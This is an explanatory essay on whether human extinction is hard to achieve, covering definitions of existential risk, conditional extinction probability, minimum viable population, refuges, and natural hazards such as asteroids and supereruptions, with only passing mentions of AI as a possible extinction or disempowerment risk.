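# Is Human Extinction Hard to Achieve? The Arguments, and How Expert Judgement Shapes Existential Risk Estimates

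## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Human extinction is the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. Over the last half-century, researchers have studied hazards that might cause it, including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens (disease agents that people have deliberately altered or created) and advanced artificial intelligence. Many researchers think extinction would be hard to achieve because a catastrophe could kill billions of people and still leave enough alive to continue the species.

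The view depends on the difference between killing almost everyone and killing everyone. A war that killed 99 per cent of today's eight billion people would leave about 80 million, slightly fewer than now live in Germany. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this difference famous in *Reasons and Persons*. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) recounts that he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that going from 99 to 100 per cent was far worse than going from peace to 99 per cent, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

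In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the British public to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and extinction. Of the 213 participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 50 (23 per cent) judged the difference between 80 per cent deaths and extinction to be greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent deaths. The share was 50 per cent in a group prompted to think about long-term consequences, and 77 per cent in a group told that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long and far better future. These answers concern how bad extinction would be and have no bearing on how likely it is. They may explain, though, why casual discussion slides from "this could kill billions" to "this could kill us all". The two outcomes are close together for someone counting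 deaths, even though the species continues only in the first.

### The outcomes

A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, but the population kept growing in the following decades.

Extinction is a much stricter condition, because it has not happened if even one village survives. An asteroid impact would cause extinction only if the blast, cold and famine together killed everyone, including people in shelters, perhaps over many years. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also distinguish extinction from the loss of reproductive viability. If the few remaining people can no longer have children, the species may be certain to end, but it is not extinct until the last of them dies. Some surveys count a fall below a few thousand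 people as extinction. This looser definition can only raise the probability, because complete extinction always involves such a fall, and it also includes falls from which humanity might recover.

Unrecoverable collapse is the permanent loss of civilisation while some people survive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller human population lives at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never returns.

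Permanent disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, possibly with everyone still alive. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch one route to it, in which people and institutions hand over one important decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer realistically take them back. Humanity might remain numerous and prosperous throughout.

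An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Existential risk means either the probability of such an event or a hazard that could cause one. Greaves's example of a catastrophe that humanity survives is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live very bad lives. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that such a transition could happen with little or no bloodshed. The EA Forum, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, has a reference entry, *Existential catastrophe*, that distinguishes the term from "the end of the world". In loose speech, that phrase usually means a collapse of civilisation, from which humanity might recover.

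Permanence is easier to establish for extinction than for the other outcomes, because extinction leaves nobody to recover. Greaves observes that someone who lived through a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last, however solid it looked. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about collapse, arguing that a society's failure to rebuild by a given date does not prove that it never will. Calling either event existential therefore means making a forecast about centuries to come.

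### Where usage differs

The term "existential risk" has a wide sense and a narrow one. The wide sense goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would ["annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential"]. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes this definition and criticises it for setting the bar too high, because it excludes disasters that cause mass suffering but that humanity survives. The US Congress used the narrow sense in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. According to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and defines global catastrophic risk separately. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use the Act's terms in the assessment that RAND,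 an American research organisation, published in response to it. A permanent world dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the Act's, so two people can give very different figures for "existential risk" and still agree about how likely extinction is.

Philosophers also differ over who counts as humanity. Greaves argues that the gradual evolution of *Homo sapiens* into another species need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, likewise extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. The biological definition is better for assessing whether a hazard could kill the last survivors, because such cases have very little bearing on that question, though they matter a good deal for what would be lost.

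The narrow definition, which depends only on whether anyone is alive, also largely avoids an objection that Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the field to one group's idea of what is valuable, and they want researchers to study the risks separately from the ethics of extinction. Their objection has force against the wide definition because people disagree about what humanity's potential consists of.

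### Four claims that people run together

The statement that extinction is hard to achieve can stand for at least four different claims:

1. Human extinction is impossible.
2. No known hazard would cause human extinction.
3. Nobody has described a convincing extinction scenario, meaning a causal account that runs from a first event to the death of the last person.
4. The probability of human extinction this century is very low.

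Impossibility is by far the strongest of these. Without a time limit it is false because, as Greaves notes, the eventual heat death of the universe will end humanity if nothing else does. A defender therefore has to mean that extinction is impossible within some period, and has to rule out every hazard that could arise in that period, including those nobody has thought of. People once took the permanence of the species for granted. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, say the secular idea that humanity could end dates back only to the Enlightenment.

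Modern sceptics generally stop short of calling human extinction impossible. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes how he and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They started from the view that people are too adaptable, plentiful and widely dispersed to be wiped out. Counting only the death of every human as extinction, and not the collapse of society, they concluded that it would be very hard for an AI system to bring about, though not completely out of the question. "Hard" here describes the obstacles an actor would have to overcome. It is not a probability, which would also depend on how likely an actor is to try and how capable it would be.

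Even if no known hazard would cause extinction, extinction could still be possible, because the list of known hazards changes. A scientist listing hazards in 1900 could not have known to include nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Hazards can also combine, and a study that rules out extinction from nuclear war and from pandemics separately has not examined a pandemic that strikes the survivors of a nuclear war.

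The lack of a convincing scenario is even weaker evidence that human extinction is impossible, because it depends on what people have managed to write down and what their readers have found convincing. Species have died out for hundreds of millions of years without anyone describing beforehand how it would happen.

An event with a very low probability can still happen. A fair coin, for example, has a less than one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row. The limit to "this century" also matters, because a small risk accumulates over time. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand in every century, the chance over a thousand centuries would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

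The most tempting inference from the lack of an extinction scenario is that extinction is improbable. The writer of an EA Forum post, *The risk of extinction from non AI threats seems really low*, makes this inference in a reply to a critic, seeing no reason to rate a known risk highly if every scenario offered for it almost certainly would not kill everyone on Earth. But the same reply allows that unknown risks could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent, and it limits the thesis to the known risks that people commonly discuss. This is a large concession, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction is not low, even if nobody can describe the sources.

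Even for familiar events, the lack of a convincing scenario does not imply a low probability. An insurer can put a sensible probability on a fire in a particular house next year without knowing which appliance will fail or who will leave a candle burning. The probability comes from other evidence, and it would not fall to zero if the insurer could not give a convincing account of how the fire would start. To conclude that extinction is improbable because no complete scenario is known, a sceptic must also assume that somebody would have found one and made it public by now if extinction were at all likely. That assumption may be true, but it needs its own evidence about how thoroughly people have searched and whether they would publish what they found.

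### Splitting the probability in two

A short formula shows where in the debate the claim belongs. For a single catastrophe,

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe).

The second factor is the conditional extinction probability, the probability of extinction given that a particular catastrophe has happened. When there are several catastrophes, an analyst works out the product for each and adds the results:

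P(extinction) = Σ P(catastrophe *i*) × P(extinction given catastrophe *i*).

In an invented example, one catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of happening this century and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction if it does. A second has these probabilities reversed. Each contributes one chance in 5,000 of extinction, and together they give one in 2,500. Yet they are quite different problems. The first is much more likely to happen, but people can be fairly confident that somebody would survive it, whereas survival would be in real doubt if the second happened.

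The claim that extinction is hard to achieve concerns the second factor. Someone can accept it and still think a terrible war or pandemic is likely. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that the second factor needs its own argument because people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that devastated the world's institutions would need an additional mechanism to kill all the survivors. Sceptics doubt that such a mechanism exists for most hazards. Those who give high estimates reply that some hazards, above all a hostile AI system, could provide one.

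The sum is valid only if the catastrophes do not overlap and the list of them is complete. A century with both a nuclear war and a pandemic would otherwise be counted twice, so the analyst has to list "nuclear war alone", "pandemic alone" and "both" as separate cases. To make the list complete, Sienicki and Sienicki, who set out the same split for AI risk, add a term for bad outcomes that occur without the specified catastrophe. They allow an analyst to omit it only by explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. For extinction in general, that term covers unknown hazards. Evidence that no known hazard would kill everyone can push every listed product towards zero without changing this term.

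The formula does not assume that the two factors are independent, but the analyst must estimate the second for the world as the catastrophe would leave it, including the state of its hospitals, harvests and trade. Both factors also depend on how broadly the analyst defines the catastrophe. "A pandemic" covers many mild cases, so its conditional extinction probability is tiny. The probability is higher for "a pandemic that kills nine people in ten", which is a far rarer event.

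Loose wording can make it unclear which factor an estimate refers to. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* describes an example from Beard and colleagues' review of published estimates. They found a figure of one in ten thousand pandemics but could not tell whether it meant that one pandemic in ten thousand would cause extinction or that only one in ten thousand would carry any risk of extinction. They rejected the second reading as implausible because any global pandemic must carry at least some risk.

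Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate either factor from past cases. A probability of this kind expresses how uncertain a person is, given the available evidence, about what will happen. An engineer can estimate a new rocket's chance of failure in the same way before its first launch.

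## Why survivors are hard to eliminate

The case for a low probability of extinction given a catastrophe starts from the size of the world's population, about 8.2 billion. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 820,000, roughly the population of Leeds. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. To leave fewer than 100, it would have to be so lethal that fewer than one person in 82 million could survive.

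A catastrophe also tends to kill the most exposed people first, so those who remain are more likely to live far from the damage or to have large stocks of food. In an EA Forum post on whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation, Luisa Rodriguez writes that catastrophes affect regions unequally, and that she found it extremely difficult to think of one that would do the same damage to infrastructure, supplies and climate everywhere. People are also adaptable. They hunted, gathered and farmed in deserts, forests and the Arctic for thousands of years before anyone had electricity or artificial fertiliser.

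To cause extinction, a catastrophe that has killed nearly everyone must therefore also kill many separate groups in different places, some of which can live off their surroundings. This argument fails if the groups are too small to sustain a population, if a single cause reaches all of them, or if nobody can survive for long in the conditions afterwards.

### How small is too small

The minimum viable population is the smallest group with a given chance of surviving for a given time. Fifty people might have a good chance of lasting twenty years but a poor chance of lasting a thousand, so a minimum population figure means very little unless the probability and time period are specified.

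Inbreeding is the best-known danger. Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that have no effect unless a child inherits the same one from both parents, and related parents are more likely to share them. Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient *F*, the probability that a person's two copies of a gene descend from a single copy in a shared ancestor. *F* is 25 per cent for the child of a brother and sister and 6.25 per cent for the child of first cousins. In an idealised closed population, the average after *t* generations is

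F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))^t,

where Nₑ is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would become inbred at the same rate. With an effective size of 50, the average person is as inbred as a child of first cousins after six or seven generations. With 500, it takes about 65 generations.

The effective size is usually much smaller than the number of people, because some are too old or too young to have children and some families are larger than others. An uneven balance of the sexes reduces it further. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives the formula for the ideal case, Nₑ = 4NₘN_f/(Nₘ + N_f), where Nₘ and N_f are the numbers of breeding men and women. Ten men and 90 women have an effective size of 36. The same paper models the harm from inbreeding by assuming that the logarithm of survival falls in proportion to the inbreeding coefficient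 *F*, with slopes of about 1.5 to 2.5 taken from historical death rates. For children of first cousins, survival would be about 9 to 14 per cent lower than without inbreeding. According to the paper, this relation is not a universal law, but if it is roughly right, a group with large families could offset the loss.

Chance is a more immediate threat to a very small group. If only six children are born in a generation, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all of them are the same sex. One sunken boat could drown most of the young adults. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated such chance events aboard an imaginary spaceship on a 6,300-year journey. The program randomly selected who died and which couples conceived each year. In ten sample runs with 60 founders and a complete ban on inbreeding, three crews died out, all within the first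 thousand years. The other seven survived, even though a disaster killed 30 per cent of the people on board in year 2500, because they had by then grown to several hundred. The survivors of a real catastrophe would start in the dangerous early period, when their group was still small.

Small groups can also lose skills, since a technique is lost if the only two people who know it die. Rodriguez takes some examples from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. More than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. In the Australian desert, eating the nardoo plant slowly depletes the body of vitamin B1 unless it is properly processed. Rodriguez replies that modern survivors would have knives, lighters and libraries. She searched a popular survival handbook for the facts that Henrich's explorers had lacked and found nearly all of them. That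 answers the worry about lost information better than the worry about practice, because people who have read how to hunt seals may still be unable to catch one.

A group also needs enough people to do the work of survival. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compared the hours of work needed to survive on Mars with the hours settlers could supply, which he put at 31.25 per cent of their total time. The work per person falls as the group grows, because several people can share one habitat or vehicle, and he found that a group needs 110 settlers to do all the work in the available hours. He calls this a rough estimate. The number should be lower on Earth, where nobody has to manufacture air.

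### Why the published figures disagree

Published estimates of the minimum group size range from about a hundred people to several thousand, and a few are higher. They differ mostly because researchers set different goals for the group.

Marin and Beluffi's own minimum was 98 founders. Under their ban on inbreeding, about half the simulated crews with 50 founders completed the journey. The success rate was 94 to 98 per cent with at least 68 founders, and every crew with 98 succeeded. They ran each case only a hundred times, so the true failure rate with 98 founders could still be up to about 3 per cent. The crews also had advantages that survivors would lack. The founders were unrelated young adults, with equal numbers of men and women, and the program adjusted the number of births every year according to how full the ship was. Marin and Beluffi describe 98 as a lower limit because their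 program left out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (random change in how common a gene variant is).

They compared their result with two earlier proposals for the size of a starship crew: 150 to 180 people, proposed by the anthropologist John Moore, and 14,000 to 44,000, proposed by the anthropologist Cameron Smith. They simulated crews of 150 and 14,000 under a fixed rule of about two children per woman, born when she was between 35 and 40. Both crews died out, the smaller after about 630 years and the larger after about 1,300. Two children per woman were too few to replace everyone who died, so 93 times as many founders only about doubled the time to extinction. For survivors, too, the birth rate may matter more than the starting number.

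Smith's figure is high because he wanted to preserve as much genetic diversity as possible. His figure for bare survival is far lower. Neatorama's *Whats the Minimum Number of People Needed to Survive an Apocalypse* (2021) quotes him as saying that populations in the low hundreds can probably last for many centuries. *World ships* (2020) agrees, provided that people plan their matings carefully to avoid inbreeding.

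Conservation biologists make a similar distinction. According to The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth*, the standard for avoiding inbreeding is an effective population size of 50, or 250 to 500 actual people, while keeping enough diversity to evolve takes an effective size of 500, or 2,500 to 5,000 people. Clabby (2010), in *A Magic Number?*, reports that an Australian team proposed 5,000 adults for mammals, insects, plants and nearly everything else, but it was aiming for much more than temporary survival.

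Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people for the minimum population. A commenter on her post traced the lower end to the economist Robin Hanson, who chose 100 because genetic studies suggested that groups of about 70 people had colonised Polynesia and the New World. Rodriguez adds that a population below the minimum would not necessarily die out. She cites a study according to which the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* weakens this example, because it estimates an effective population size of about 1,560 that lasted some 20 generations. Medieval Jewish communities could also trade with their neighbours, which the last people on Earth could not do.

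Survivors only need to last until their numbers grow, so the figures in the hundreds are more relevant to extinction than those in the thousands. But the lowest figures depend on healthy founders and careful planning. A random group of survivors would be much safer if it had several hundred people in one place rather than 98.

### Past population bottlenecks

The human past might offer a direct test. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and estimated that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens* existed. The method relies on the fact that any two copies of a gene descend from a single earlier copy. In a small population, these lines of descent merge quickly because there are few possible ancestors, so an unusual number of mergers around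 the same date suggests that few people were having children then.

Other researchers doubt the result. In *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) found that the proposed population history fits the genetic data worse than one without such a bottleneck. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer points to human fossils of about this age from many parts of the world. He would expect a wider gap in the fossil record if the change in climate had been severe everywhere.

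Genetic methods are also less reliable that far back. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* found an apparent bottleneck 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago but dismissed it as a likely artefact of inaccurate dating. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* had earlier estimated a milder fall, from an effective population size of 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. The population plausibly fell at some point in that period, but the figure of 1,280 is uncertain.

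A more recent bottleneck has better support. *Indigenous Arabs are descendants of the earliest split from ancient Eurasian populations* finds that the effective size of the populations ancestral to people outside Africa was lowest about 60,000 years ago. Other studies of non-African genomes show the same pattern. But other people were living in Africa at the time, so the species' survival did not depend on the migrants.

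If the bottleneck of 1,280 were confirmed, it would show that a human population can stay very small for more than 100,000 years, which is strong evidence that a few thousand people are not bound to die out. But we still wouldn't know how often such small populations survive, because those that died out left no descendants whose genomes we could study.

### Refuges

A refuge is a place or group, planned or accidental, isolated enough to escape a catastrophe. The EA Forum post *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* lists government bunkers, private shelters, submarines ("sardines" is slang for submariners) and 100 to 200 uncontacted peoples. It cites the researcher Nick Beckstead, who concluded that building more refuges was mostly a poor investment, partly because so many already exist. But the people in a refuge can continue the species only if they can stay there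 as long as the danger lasts, then feed themselves and raise children.

Submarines are very well hidden, but their crews cannot stay at sea for long. A nuclear-powered submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water, so the main limit is food, which the crew cannot grow on board. Patrols usually last about three months. Most crews are also largely male, which lowers their effective population size. By the formula for unequal numbers of men and women, a crew of 130 men and 20 women would have an effective size of about 69.

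A private bunker may hold food for a few weeks and a large government one for months or perhaps years, but the occupants must eventually come out to farm. A bunker meant to keep a government working may also contain few people young enough to have children. About a thousand people spend the winter at research stations in Antarctica, some of them cut off from flights for months. They depend almost entirely on imported food and fuel, so they too would have to leave before their supplies ran out.

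Islands can do much better. On Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, fewer than 250 people fish, grow potatoes and raise families, although ships bring their fuel and medicines. New Zealand has more than five million people and exports food, so it could support a population indefinitely if crops still grew. But a disease could reach it more easily than Tristan da Cunha, because it is much better connected to the rest of the world.

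Uncontacted peoples already feed themselves and raise children without outside supplies, and there is no obvious limit to how long they could continue. They are vulnerable because their groups are small, have little immunity to common diseases and each depend on one forest or stretch of coast.

Submarines, bunkers and polar stations therefore help mainly against dangers that pass within months or a few years. Even then, their occupants may have to find other people, because the isolation that protects them also keeps each group small. Rodriguez estimated how much land survivors would have to search to find another group if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land. Groups of ten would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, and groups of 100 an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She ignored mountains and seas and assumed that people wanted to meet.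 Survivors of a pandemic might avoid strangers for years, though she thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation. *World ships* proposes a compromise for starships, with separate villages of about 1,000 people that exchange visitors and marriage partners in normal times and isolate themselves during an outbreak.

### Independent groups and common causes

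Separate groups give strong protection if their fates are independent. Suppose that 100 isolated groups each have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving. The probability that all of them die is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. Although each group will probably die, at least one will almost certainly survive.

Rodriguez made the same kind of calculation for 800,000 survivors. If they live in 80 groups of 10,000 and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the probability of extinction is 45 per cent. If each group's chance is 90 per cent, the highest she finds believable, the probability of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000. If the survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, it is about 1 in 3,000 even when each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, though smaller groups are presumably easier to wipe out.

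These results depend on independence, and a single common cause can overturn them. Suppose that the 100 groups also face a 10 per cent chance of something that reaches and kills all of them. If it does not happen, each group keeps its 5 per cent chance of surviving. The probability of extinction is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.006 ≈ 0.105,

or about 10.5 per cent. Adding more groups hardly helps. With 1,000 groups the second term practically disappears, but the total is still 10 per cent.

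The common cause can make extinction much more likely without being certain to kill everyone. If it cuts each group's chance of surviving from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the probability that all 100 die when it happens is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The overall probability of extinction is then about 4 per cent, seven times the figure for independent groups.

Rodriguez acknowledges that her method underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are correlated. She thinks independence is a reasonable assumption after a severe collapse, because survivors would be far apart, with little transport between them, and would differ in their skills and willingness to cooperate. But they would also share some influences, including a colder climate and the shock and distrust that might follow the deaths of nearly everyone they knew. Her reasons for assuming independence are convincing for local droughts,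 floods and feuds, but much less so for a cause that acts on the whole planet or an adversary that pursues survivors from place to place. We can't estimate how likely such a cause is by counting refuges, so we have to study each hazard.

### Surviving the following decades

The main objection to the argument is that people who survive the event may still die out in the decades after it. A group with a 95 per cent chance of getting through each year has only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. Stored food spoils, tools break, and a group that survived its first winter by luck may die in a later one.

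Commenters on Rodriguez's post suggested several ways the outcome could be worse than she expects. Starving people might hunt edible animals to extinction, leaving the land able to support fewer hunter-gatherers than before. Modern crop varieties might yield less than traditional ones without fertiliser and pesticides. Groups might also keep fighting after there was enough food for everyone, out of revenge or because each feared the other would attack first. Rodriguez cites David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters, as one of the experts who do not expect the population to fall below the minimum viable level. He replied that he still considered the probability of extinction non-negligible.

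Defenders answer partly with historical examples. One commenter noted that food production per person did not break down after the Black Death or after smallpox reached the Americas. These recoveries are encouraging, but they followed losses much smaller than 99.99 per cent, and the climate still allowed farming.

The stronger reply is that a large part of humanity already lives with little help from industry. Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers. She assumes that at least 10 per cent of them would keep the land and supplies they need after a collapse that left the climate unchanged, and one critic thought that figure far too low. These people already know how to farm. But they depend on the weather, so they are a much better safeguard against the loss of trade and electricity than against years of cold and darkness.

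Heavy losses would also leave more supplies for each survivor. Rodriguez calculated that 800,000 people could in theory live for at least fifty years on what was left behind. Much of the food would spoil before then, but she expects the stocks to last several years or even decades, long enough for people to learn to farm and fish.

She concludes that extinction would be fairly unlikely even after a catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of people, destroyed much of the world's infrastructure and temporarily changed the climate. The evidence for this is thin. She spent about an hour on whether the survivors could withstand later droughts, storms and epidemics, and she calls the whole study a first step. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even before allowing for damage to infrastructure or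 the climate. Even 8,000 is eight times the top of her range for the minimum viable population.

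## Natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 195,000 years ago, and the species has since survived ice ages, huge volcanic eruptions and many epidemics. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record of survival to calculate how high the natural risk of extinction could be. Their method covers all natural hazards together, including those that nobody has identified.

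### The survival record

Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, m, every year. Its chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, and its chance of surviving T years is (1 − m)^T. When m is small, this is almost exactly

P(survival for T years) = e^(−mT).

Over a record of 200,000 years, an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 gives an mT of about 14.3 and a chance of surviving this long of about 6 in 10 million. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 gives an mT of about 2.3 and a chance of about 10 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper limit on the natural risk and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one.

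The 10 per cent is the chance of surviving this long if the risk were that high. The chance that the risk is that high also depends on how plausible each level of risk seemed beforehand. Someone who began by treating every level as equally plausible would also put that chance at 10 per cent, while someone who already expected a low risk would put it lower.

A longer record gives a tighter limit. A fossil from Morocco may push the origin of modern humans back to about 315,000 years ago, and the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species such as *Homo erectus*, is about two million years old.

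| Length of record | Annual risk that makes survival a one-in-a-million event | Annual risk that makes survival a 10 per cent event |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years (*Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

A single species might face a higher risk of extinction than the figure for the genus suggests. *Homo* has lasted two million years because at least one of its species was always alive, but *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and several others died out. Still, even the looser limit of 1 in 87,000 a year amounts to about 1 in 870 a century, and the true risk could be far lower.

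### Can survivors trust their own record?

Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. If modern humans always took 200,000 years to learn to date fossils, anyone dating fossils would find that humans had survived at least that long, however dangerous the world had been.

To test how much this could distort the limit, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a second random event to their model, the arrival of people able to study their own past. If this event is equally likely every year, the distortion is small, even when the event would take billions of years on average. The likely limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the nearly certain limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. A long record is still evidence of a low risk because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that ever develop science must do so early. If a species typically lasted 1,000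 years and science typically took a million, the exceptions would develop science after about 1,000 years and would see only a short record.

This reply fails if science cannot arrive early. In the extreme case, where science always takes exactly 200,000 years to arrive, we can learn nothing about the risk from a 200,000-year record of survival. The annual risk could have been 1 in 10,000, and humanity could have survived by luck, with a probability of about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible because chance plays some part in nearly every biological and cultural process. They also point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

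Their better evidence comes from other species, because whether those species survived had little effect on whether humans would exist to study them. The highest typical extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. The median human or near-human species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. All of these figures are consistent with the limit.

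The risk researcher Seth Baum raised a different objection in 2023. The survival record reflects hazards as our ancestors faced them, but modern civilisation is fragile in ways that theirs was not. An eruption today could cut off electricity and imported grain, which foragers did not depend on. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make natural hazards worse, for example if a government mistakes a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates. But they argue that the record still limits how much of the danger can be natural. For a natural hazard to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year now, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the tightest limit is right.

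Baum's objection is a stronger reason to worry about the collapse of civilisation than about human extinction. A society that depends on power stations and container ships can collapse more easily than a band of foragers, but there are now far more people, in far more places, than there were 100,000 years ago, including at least a billion subsistence farmers.

### Asteroids and comets

An asteroid about 10 kilometres across struck near the Gulf of Mexico 66 million years ago and ended the age of the dinosaurs. The blast and heat from such an impact can kill people thousands of kilometres away. Hot debris falling back to Earth starts fires, and dust, soot and sulphur compounds in the upper atmosphere block sunlight for years. Plants stop growing, so most people far from the impact would face cold and hunger.

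In RAND's 2024 assessment, Willis and colleagues expect an impact of this size to cause human extinction unless people prepare well in advance. They cite a source on the global effects of the ancient impact but don't explain how the last survivors would die. Jean-Marc Salotti, who calculated the minimum number of settlers for Mars, argued in 2022 that some populations would survive. The fossil record supports both views to some extent. Nearly all large land animals died, and humans are fairly large. But birds, small mammals and crocodiles survived without stored food, fuel or any understanding of what had happened. People with large food stocks, or with access to fish and some way to keep warm, would have a better chance than the dinosaurs did.

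This disagreement makes little difference to the overall risk because such impacts are rare. Impacts that throw up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids more than a kilometre across that could hit Earth, and none of those is on course to do so in the next century. Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid of that size will hit Earth in the next hundred years at about 1 in 120,000. Even if every such impact killed everyone, which is very unlikely for the smaller ones, asteroids would add less than 1 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction this century.

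Comets are harder to rule out. Willis and colleagues put the risk of a comet impact at less than 1 per cent of the risk from asteroids. But comets tend to be larger and faster, and astronomers may see one only months or a few years before it arrives. That might be too late to deflect it, though it would leave some time to store food.

### Supervolcanic eruptions

A supereruption throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, about a hundred times as much as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. Fast-moving clouds of hot gas and rock would kill nearly everyone within about 100 kilometres, and ash could ruin crops thousands of kilometres away. The worldwide danger comes from sulphur dioxide, which forms droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. These droplets can reflect sunlight for several years.

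Willis and colleagues expect global cooling of about 1 to 2°C, with regional changes of up to 4°C in either direction. In one model they cite, plant growth fell by half in the first two years. They estimate that hundreds of millions to billions of people would die, mostly from hunger, but they have little confidence in these numbers because peer-reviewed research is scarce. The survivors would include people with food stocks and those whose local harvests did not fail. The cooling would last about one to three years, but vegetation could take decades to recover.

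Supereruptions are much more common than large impacts. Older estimates of the average interval between them were as high as 714,000 years, but the estimates fell as geologists accounted for eroded and undiscovered deposits. Willis and colleagues now put the interval at about 15,000 years. At that rate, humans have lived through about 13 supereruptions in 200,000 years. If every supereruption caused human extinction, the chance of humans surviving that long would be e^(−13.3), or less than two in a million.

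The same calculation can put a rough limit on the probability that a supereruption would cause human extinction. If each one had a 17 per cent chance of doing so, humanity would have had about a 10 per cent chance of surviving them all. Over the two million years of the genus *Homo*, with about 133 eruptions, a 1.7 per cent chance per eruption would give the same odds of survival. This assumes that eruptions were equally frequent throughout and that modern people are no more vulnerable than their ancestors. The result is reassuring about a typical supereruption, but it is weaker evidence about the largest ones.

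The largest volcanic eruption of the past two million years was Toba, in what is now Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers once thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, because genetic studies suggested the population had shrunk around the same time. Later evidence has weakened this theory. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite climate records from Africa that show no severe volcanic winter and archaeological finds that show people in South Africa thriving before and after the eruption. Most great apes also had no population bottleneck in this period, with eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans as possible exceptions. The climate records average conditions over decades, so they could miss a short, terrible winter followed by a quick recovery. But if Toba had come close to killing all humans, we would expect clearer signs of damage to other species.

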